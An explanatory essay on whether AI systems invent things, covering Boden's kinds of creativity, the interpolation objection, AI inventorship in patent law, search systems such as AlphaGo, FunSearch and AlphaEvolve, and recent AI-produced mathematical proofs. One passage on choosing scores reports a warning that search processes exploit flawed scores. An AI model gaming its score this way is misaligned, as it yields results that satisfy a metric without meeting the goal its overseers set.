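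Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. A program called JAPE did this on a small scale, using a network of more than 30,000 linked words and some rules to build puns such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." The chess computer Deep Blue is a disputed example. It once combined moves in a way so unlike a computer that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, accused its makers of cheating. Boden lists this as combinational, but in *Creativity in a Nutshell* she treats chess as a fixed space of possible moves, which would make finding a good one exploratory instead.

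In *exploratory* creativity, a person or program works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, to see what its rules allow. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway and finding a village that was already on the map. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON worked within a style that Cohen gave it, and used colours he said he would not have had the courage to try. He called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. AlphaGo's famous move 37 is also exploration, because it broke none of the rules of Go.

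People have argued more about BACON, a family of programs that recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. Its builders programmed it to look for mathematical relationships, trying the simplest first. Critics objected that the great step for Galileo and his successors was asking whether mathematics described nature at all, and that BACON's builders had already settled that question. Of the five choices, people made the first and much of the second, and the program found the candidate laws. Boden agrees that BACON only explored, but adds that chemists and physicists spend nearly all their time exploring. Anyone who refuses to count exploration as invention would also have to exclude many human inventions.

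*Transformational* creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can think things they could not think before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé explained benzene by proposing that its carbon atoms formed a ring, which led to a new branch of chemistry.

Many people doubt that a program could produce new ideas, because they think it cannot go beyond its own rules. Boden answers that the rules may include instructions for changing the rules, as in programs that mutate their own code at random and keep the best results. Some critics accept that this can produce improvements but not fundamentally new abilities. They say a program that simulates vision might evolve better eyes, but could not evolve a first eye unless its programmers had already included light in the simulation.

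Boden's counterexample comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers were evolving electronic circuits in real hardware. They wanted an oscillator but got a circuit that worked as a primitive radio, picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The researchers had not included radio waves in the problem. Still, the result depended on accidents, such as a soldering iron left plugged in on a neighbouring bench, and Boden doubts that anyone could produce another new sensor on purpose. The circuit is perhaps the best evidence that a machine can transform a space, although it is a rather poor model of how Kekulé did it.

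The boundary is blurred, as Boden admits, because even a trivial rule change makes something possible that was not possible before. Her ranking of difficulty is also out of date. In 2009 she thought that good combinations were the hardest for computers to produce, because no system had anything like an adult's stock of concepts and associations. Language models have since learned a large stock of both from much of what people have written.

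### The objection that models only interpolate

The same dependence on human writing underlies a more technical version of Lovelace's objection. It holds that a trained model only *interpolates*, meaning that it fills the gaps between its training examples and fails outside them. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) classifies a task as beyond a language model's reach if it requires extrapolation from the training data, depends on causal structures that the data lack, or relies on information from after the data end. Models asked to generate scientific data for such tasks produced results that violated physical laws and numbers that were statistically abnormal. Step-by-step guidance made the scale of the numbers more plausible but did not make them valid.

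Breaking physical laws is a real failure that a careful chemist would have caught. But making up data is a strange test of originality. Even a chemist with a brilliant hypothesis about a new reaction has to run the experiment to get the measurements.

The objection also needs an exact meaning for "between". The usual one relies on the *convex hull*, which for points on a flat surface is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a point $x$ lies in the hull of the examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if it is a weighted average of them:

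$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_n x_n, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n = 1$$

A model interpolates when it handles a point inside the hull, and extrapolates when the point is outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition interpolation "almost surely never happens" on any dataset with more than 100 dimensions. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a program that recognises a new picture of a cat is already extrapolating.

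When examples have many dimensions, a new one is very unlikely to have old ones on every side of it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area of a flat disc, but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Nearly all the examples therefore sit close to the surface, like points on a circle, each of which lies outside the polygon that joins the others.

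Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking inside the networks. A neural network recodes its input in a series of layers, and in the last layer before the output, most of the test samples lay inside the hull of the training samples. So whether a model interpolates depends partly on which representation of the data one examines. The two papers agree, however, that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to performance. Bonnasse-Gahot found that accuracy depended more on how close a sample was to the training examples.

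The hull is an even worse guide to originality. Adding a little random noise to a training photograph will very probably produce an image outside the hull, but nobody would call it a new picture. An interpolation, meanwhile, can still be original. On a chart of metals by their percentages of copper and tin, bronze lies on the straight line between the two pure metals, yet it is harder than either, and its discovery was important enough that the Bronze Age is named after it.

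Neither side's argument settles anything about ideas, because there is no agreed way to plot a theory or a proof as a point. A proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still establish something nobody knew. Nor does extrapolating in this sense show that a model is inventive, since a model that only labels images of cats may do it too.

Some of the objection's appeal comes from the phrase "mere pattern matching". In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan (2026) argues that people's intuitions about the limits of pattern matching are wrong. The main evidence is that language models can make sense of "Jabberwocky" language, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. This counts against the assumption that pattern matching works only when the training data contain exactly the right example, although making sense of a strange text is not the same as inventing something.

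### Who conceived the invention

Patent offices and courts have to decide whose idea an invention was, because a patent needs an owner. US law treats this separately from whether the invention is new. An examiner can establish novelty by comparing the invention with what is already public. Inventorship depends on *conception*, which the courts define as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan is not enough, and neither is building what somebody else has described. Of the five choices, only coming up with the candidate idea makes someone an inventor.

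The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether a machine could qualify as an inventor. He applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor, and said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the patent office's refusal. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", and the court held that the word means a human being. The judges said they did not need to consider metaphysical questions about the nature of invention, and they did not decide whether DABUS had thought of anything. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in 2023.

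The US patent office has changed how it decides whether someone who used AI counts as an inventor. In February 2024 it began applying the test for joint inventors, under which the person had to have made a significant contribution. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and considers only whether a person conceived the invention. The test for joint inventors still applies among people who work together, but not between a person and an AI system.

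Under these rules, an invention that no person conceived has no inventor, so it cannot have a valid US patent. The company that ran the system can try to keep the invention secret, but if it publishes the details, it cannot use a patent to stop others from copying the invention.

It is less clear which inventions fall into this gap. Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the agent returns one that works. She had only a goal when she typed the request, but she might argue that she conceived the molecule when she read the answer and understood it. The law can credit someone who makes a compound by accident and then recognises what it is. It is uncertain whether a court would extend that reasoning to a finished design that comes with an explanation of why it works. A colleague who designed most of the molecule herself and had software try small variations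 on one end has a much stronger claim.

The guidance treats AI as a tool, as Margaryan does. Under the law, this means the system gets no credit for an invention, but it does not make the system's user the inventor. Margaryan goes further and argues that people make every decision. If that were so, some person would have conceived every invention, and none would lack a human inventor.

Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their own part. They name the inventors themselves, and the patent office ordinarily presumes that they are right. Mathematicians have no court to settle disputes over credit for AI-written proofs, but a company accused of infringing a patent can challenge the named inventors in court. Its lawyers could ask for the prompts, which might show that the machine came up with the invention after the applicant gave it only a goal.

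## How search and training produce ideas nobody supplied

In many of the best-documented cases where a company's prompts gave an AI system only a goal, the invention came from *generation and testing*. A program proposes many candidates, scores them, keeps the best, and uses the scores to change what it proposes next.

A search program needs far fewer tries if it keeps its best attempt and builds on it. Suppose a good design needs ten improvements, one after another, and each try has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one. A program that had to make all ten in a single try would succeed about once in $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, tries. A program that keeps each improvement needs about 100 tries per improvement, or 1,000 altogether. Nobody has to know the finished design in advance, but the score has to rise with each improvement. If the score stays at zero until all ten are in place, the program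 still needs about $10^{20}$ tries.

David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, describes its training similarly in an interview that *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes and summarises. He attributes new ideas to millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other.

### AlphaGo and Move 37

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can try every continuation. AlphaGo needed a way to pick out promising moves and a quick way to score the resulting positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a neural network for each task.

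The *policy network* gives every legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions in games people played online, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The researchers then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against its earlier versions and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

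The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. When the researchers instead used many positions from each human game, the network memorised the results and judged new positions badly.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the search records the policy network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average score of the positions that followed, $Q(s,a)$. It then repeatedly tries the move with the highest value of

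$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

AlphaGo scores each new position the search reaches by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. It uses that score to update the averages for all the moves that led there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus $u$ steers the search towards moves that a human expert would probably play, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move. If one move has a probability of 1 in 2 and an untried move has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first move's bonus falls to the level of the second's only after 4,999 tries. Human habits therefore strongly influence where the search looks first, but the move it plays depends increasingly on the scores.

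In March 2016, AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo was surely creative.

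*AlphaGo*, a page by Google DeepMind, which built the program, puts the chance of move 37 being played at 1 in 10,000. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, this was the policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to choose the move.

Most legal moves in a Go position are bad, and a good model of expert play will give many of them tiny probabilities. Move 37's low probability is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The move was remarkable because the search chose it anyway, using scores that came largely from self-play. People can also depart this far from human habit. Google DeepMind gives the same probability for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win.

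AlphaGo's search also worked better with the original policy network, which imitated people, than with the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So AlphaGo was using a model of human players to suggest moves when it found one that almost no human would play.

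### Learning Go without human games

Move 37 may still have owed something to those 30 million human positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much a program needed human positions in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no human games, and it began by playing at random.

AlphaGo Zero has one network that both suggests moves and predicts the winner. A search guided by this network usually selects much stronger moves than the network would suggest alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

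The researchers recorded when AlphaGo Zero discovered *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that people have refined over centuries. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was weak. By 47 hours it most often played one common among human professionals, but later it favoured a previously unknown variation. In Boden's terms, the professionals' sequence was new only to the program, while the later variation was new in history. Silver says that top players have since adopted some of AlphaGo Zero's joseki.

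Human beginners learn early about ladders, a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting training.

AlphaGo Zero's play is strong evidence against the claim that a trained system can only fill gaps between human examples, because it had no human examples. However, the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator of its world, which few inventors have.

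Poker is harder to simulate because players cannot see each other's cards, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus beat leading professionals at it. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its creator, Noam Brown, recalls that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot. Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000. Professionals had mostly ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. Brown says overbets, made in the right situations and with the right mix of hands, have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

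### Programs that a language model rewrites

Most problems have no opponent to play against, but if a computer can score the answers, a program can still improve them by *evolutionary search*. The program makes variations on the best answers so far and keeps those that score well. Older systems often made these variations at random, while FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model write them.

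In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which concerns lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of these lists with no three on a line, meaning that no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. When $n = 2$, there are nine lists, and a cap set can contain at most four of them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to $n = 6$.

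The researchers wrote a function that checks whether a collection is a cap set and returns its size. They also wrote a short program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that gave every list a priority of zero.

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
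2. The language model writes a new version.
3. FunSearch runs the new function, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. The process repeats, so successful functions shape later prompts.

The database is divided into separate "islands", each with its own population of functions, which helps keep one mediocre idea from taking over the whole search. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from the surviving islands.

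After roughly a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 lists for $n = 8$, beating the previous record of 496. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, November 2026) still listed 512 as the best known size for $n = 8$. With help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Holden also found a record cap set of 1,104 lists for $n = 9$. Two of the new set's three layers are each equivalent to FunSearch's set.

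Holden's construction also shows that FunSearch's set can be made by copying parts of a 112-point cap set from the 1970s. In hindsight the answer was close to classical mathematics, although nobody had found it. It still wasn't a copy, because no single source contained the 512 lists or a method for producing them.

FunSearch also improved a more general result. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set for lists of length $n$, then $c_n^{1/n}$ measures how fast that size grows with $n$, and mathematicians want to know its limit as $n$ increases. The 512-element cap set gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$, slightly below the lower bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved. The researchers therefore had FunSearch look for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

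FunSearch first raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, which no person had written, and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the positions in each list. They restricted the search to sets with that kind of symmetry, and FunSearch reached 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The researchers' contribution was essential to this result.

*X-evolve* (2025), another evolutionary search with a language model, raised FunSearch's bound slightly, to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) raised it to more than 2.2292. That improvement on FunSearch's figure is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on the previous record. The limit cannot be higher than about 2.755.

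FunSearch found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common method puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left over. This avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. In simulations with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common method.

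Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the language model made little use of the problem's context and was mainly a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". Their results did not depend much on which model they used. If they are right, the idea of the 512 set emerged over many rounds of suggestion and selection, and there was no single moment when the model produced it.

### AlphaEvolve

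*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed 10 or 20. The system uses a fast language model for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. It needs thousands of samples, compared with FunSearch's millions.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer. Each program received the best answer so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to make large improvements to crude answers, while later ones specialised in small adjustments to answers that were already good.

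AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1. It started from a standard optimisation program and made 15 successive changes to it.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubts that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices has much practical value. He points out that one complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so the method would not save any multiplications on matrices of ordinary numbers. He also notes that theorists already had methods that are faster for enormous matrices, though wholly impractical. These are good reasons not to call the result a breakthrough in computing, but it is still new, and mathematicians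 had been looking for such a method for 56 years.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One problem where it did better was the *kissing number* in 11 dimensions, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. The best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593, a record that other AI systems have since broken.

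Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), whose code is public, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Agents that share a problem

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, an ordinary program controls the search and repeatedly prompts a language model for one more change. A language-model agent can take over much of that control, deciding what to try, writing and running code, reading the results and abandoning approaches that are failing. It may continue for hours or days. Several copies can also divide a problem, with one planning the work and others exploring different parts or checking results.

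Agents on a platform called EinsteinArena could submit arrangements of spheres, inspect each other's partial results and build on them. Together they raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from AlphaEvolve's 593 to 604, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Yang and colleagues used their own multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, to find new records in 19 other dimensions. The gains ranged from a single sphere in dimensions 25 and 27 to 8,736 spheres in dimension 43. The agents often made progress by changing how they described the problem. The previous best arrangement in 25 dimensions had 197,579 spheres and appeared to be full, but the system made room for one more by shifting a layer of 552 spheres as a unit. In 38 dimensions, it added 288 spheres by searching a part of a known lattice (a regular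 grid of points) that the earlier construction had not used.

With FunSearch, people noticed the symmetry and changed the search. Qiushi Engine made comparable changes by itself, so it chose more of its own approach than FunSearch did. But people chose the kissing problem, and several of Qiushi Engine's constructions extend arrangements that others had published. Its records for dimensions 49 to 55 lasted less than two months before *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) raised them.

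### Why the verifier matters

Some simple arithmetic shows why all these systems depend on a good verifier. Suppose each candidate is good with probability $p$. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of getting at least one good candidate is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one candidate in 1,000 is good, 1,000 tries give about a 63% chance of finding at least one good candidate, and 3,000 tries give about 95%. A system can be wrong nearly every time and still produce something valuable if each try takes little time and computation.

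The formula assumes that the tries are independent. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then they are little more useful than one copy. For this reason, FunSearch used islands to help keep its candidates varied. AlphaGo's human-like suggestions had a similar effect.

Producing a good candidate is also useless if nobody can pick it out. Suppose a verifier passes every good candidate but also passes a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The share of passing candidates that are really good is

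$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 1/1000$ and $f = 1\%$, this is only about 9%. Out of 1,000 candidates, the test approves, on average, the one good candidate and about ten bad ones. About ten of every eleven discoveries it approves are therefore false, even though it correctly rejects 99% of bad candidates.

More computing power does not solve this problem, because a million candidates would still yield about 1,000 good ones among 11,000 that pass, or 9%. A better verifier helps. If a second test also wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 91% of the candidates that pass both are good. If the verifier never passes a bad candidate, everything that passes is good, however rare good candidates are.

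Cap sets and kissing numbers have verifiers of this kind. Any two lists in a cap set determine the third list on their line, so a computer only has to confirm that the third is missing from the set. Checking all 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 lists takes a computer well under a second. If each of FunSearch's million candidates had needed a week at one laboratory bench, testing them would have taken about 19,000 years, and some of the results would have been wrong. Novikov and colleagues therefore excluded problems that require experiments by hand.

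AI systems advanced first in games, mathematics and programming largely because results in these fields can be checked quickly and exactly. A system can make millions of mistakes with little consequence and learn from reliable scores. Exact checking also makes success easier to demonstrate, so the lead of these fields may look somewhat larger than it is. In business, for example, an AI system may already have proposed an excellent strategy that nobody can distinguish from the many poor ones.

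An exact verifier may still give a search too little guidance. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues said FunSearch was unsuited to proving theorems because it needed scores that distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. A proof checker normally shows only whether a proof is valid, so it gives no credit for partial progress, like the score that stays at zero until all ten improvements are in place. Language models have since become good enough at mathematics to produce whole proofs that pass. In the formula, $p$ is now high enough that a system can often succeed without a score for partial progress.

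### What people still choose

Novikov and colleagues say that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". This is roughly right, but people also decide some of the "how" when they choose the search space, the score and when to stop.

The choice of search space determines which ideas a system can reach. AlphaGo Zero could discover any sequence of legal moves, but it could not propose a better board game. FunSearch's researchers had it build cap sets by adding one list at a time, and later restricted it to symmetrical admissible sets. Novikov and colleagues sometimes started AlphaEvolve from their own ideas for multiplying matrices, although the result with 48 multiplications came from a simple initial program.

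The score may take much longer to get right. Google DeepMind (2025) says it set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because in mathematics the score may simply be the number of spheres, whereas an expert with a messier problem may not know how to state a requirement until the system has violated it. Dharna and colleagues warn that the process that finds brilliant moves will also exploit a flawed score.

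The choice of when to stop can change which idea a system produces. If the researchers had ended AlphaGo Zero's training at 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often would have been one professionals already used, and they might have concluded that it had only rediscovered human knowledge. FunSearch's users can take the best program found so far at any point, and for some problems its researchers ran the search several times and reported the best result.

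Davis therefore asked Google DeepMind to publish how many hours people spent on AlphaEvolve's results, how many settings the team tried, how much computing power the team used, and what happened on the problems where AlphaEvolve failed to beat the record. A reader can confirm that the arrangement of 593 spheres is valid, but cannot tell from the arrangement how much human direction went into finding it.

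## Mathematical results and where their ideas came from

For one mathematical result, Anthropic published much of the information that Davis had wanted about AlphaEvolve. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the prompt, counts the failed ideas and links to transcripts of the work. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude, the company's language model, to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In August 2026, Claude did not prove the hypothesis but proved a different theorem. A mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis that November.

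### A theorem nobody requested

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero, called its zeros, determine how the primes are spread out. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line, the *critical line*.

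While nobody could prove this for every zero, mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. There are infinitely many zeros, so they count up to a height $T$. If $N(T)$ is the number of zeros up to that height and $N_0(T)$ is the number of those on the line, a proven share of $c$ means that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{N_0(T)}{N(T)}\ge c$$

In words, the fraction on the line cannot stay below $c$ by any fixed amount as $T$ grows. Decades of work had brought $c$ to 41.6%, and Claude raised it to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* points out that even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few zeros off the line would not change the fraction when there are infinitely many zeros.

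Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, chose the original question when he told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody told Claude to work on the share of zeros. Scientific American reports that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to this related problem, while Anthropic describes the theorem as an unintended by-product of the original attempt. In both accounts, the new target came from Claude, but it was a well-known problem with a record to beat, so mathematicians already thought it worth solving.

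Sumner left the approach to Claude as well. In the first of two sessions, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 *subagents*, copies of Claude that each took on part of the job. Two of them developed the key mathematical ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Scientific American merges the two sessions, which wrongly suggests that the 60 subagents vetted the 650 ideas.

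Most of Sumner's other messages were encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". They contained no mathematics, but they determined whether the work continued. Without the order to try again, it would probably have ended with 650 failures and no theorem. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past its early doubts. That may be right, but a single run with no comparison is weak evidence.

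The candidate idea joined two lines of research. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed, but they assumed that the hypothesis was true. Several recent papers had removed that assumption. Claude combined them with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000, and built a *quadratic form* in which zeros on the critical line give rise to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones. It then used an inequality that limits how few directions there can be, given two totals. The simplest inequality of this kind says that for any $r$ numbers,

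$$(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r)^2\le r\,(\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_r^2)$$

Suppose some unknown numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 200. Then at least $100^2/200=50$ of them must be nonzero. In fact, at least 50 must be positive, because negative numbers lower the sum while still adding to the squares. So we can prove that many of the numbers are positive without finding any of them. Anthropic says the step that made the proof work was the decision to treat zeros on and off the line together.

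All the ingredients came from people, but none of their papers contained the theorem and nobody had specified it, so Claude originated it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

Both AI and people evaluated the result. Subagents ran thousands of numerical checks, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and searched 54 papers to see whether it was already known. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check it too. Two Anthropic mathematicians did so, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude and another employee also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude offered to write up the findings, and Anthropic decided to publish them.

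Searching for a theorem may not turn up the papers its ideas came from. Maynard praised the announcement for acknowledging earlier work, but despite the 54 papers, its first version left out a mathematician named Aryan, who was the first to make Montgomery's techniques work without their assumption. Anthropic added the name three days later.

### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points are placed on a flat surface.

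In a square grid of $n$ points with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $2n$ pairs. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, a step of five spaces along a row or column has length 1, and so does a step of three spaces one way and four the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Each point then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $6n$ pairs. Finer grids improve on this very slowly. The best reach about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, and the $C/\log\log n$ term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

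Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026), states that for infinitely many $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The original proof did not give a value for $\delta$.

The result was surprising because most mathematicians believed the conjecture and because the counterexample used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions and had never before been applied successfully to this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman calling the construction "intimidating". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's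 leading journals, "without any hesitation".

The model discovered that existing number theory could settle a question about dots on a page. Its proof uses towers of number systems, each containing the one before. The blogger vzocca notes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that mathematicians had already built such towers for other purposes. The model's proof needed only towers of finite depth, and the people who wrote the human version supplied a stronger form.

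Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved on that discovery. A group of four then used related techniques to disprove, for real numbers, a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which holds that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. This second use makes the original idea harder to dismiss as luck.

### Hundreds of papers at once

A single success may have taken thousands of unreported hints. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence because people told the model so little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the released papers solved or made progress on 372 problems.

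When a model is given only a single prompt, no one can nudge it towards an answer halfway through. The prompt can still provide some help, since a person who states a well-formed conjecture has already guessed what is likely to be true. But for most of these results, the approach and the candidate proof must have come from the model.

The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, so the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published represent only its best work. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

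The best results were very good by human standards. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one of the proofs, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

### Shortening a proof to see what is in it

The ideas in long proofs written by AI tend to be hard to find, and readers have to find them before they can learn whether they are new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen complains that an OpenAI proof in quantum computing explains routine preparation at length, then introduces its crucial step deep in the text as if it were obvious. He asked other experts whether they found the calculations familiar.

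Mathematicians have rewritten the proofs in the October release. One paper showed that *Landau–Siegel zeros* do not exist. These are hypothetical real zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. The generalised Riemann hypothesis requires a real part of 1/2. If Landau–Siegel zeros had existed, the primes would have behaved very strangely. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, had spent decades trying to rule them out.

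In the following weeks people posted simpler and simpler versions of the proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. Ben Green of Oxford produced one that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, called "particularly elegant". He had reached it in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Others then used Astra and a Claude model to adjust Green's version. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages by aiming for more elementary, classical tools. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, first asks an AI for the main ideas, then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back to the AI when he gets stuck.

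The proof is three pages long and uses mostly classical tools, which gives both sides of the argument about originality some evidence. It makes the result look close to existing mathematics. But experts had long had these tools and badly wanted to prove the theorem, so they probably lacked only an idea.

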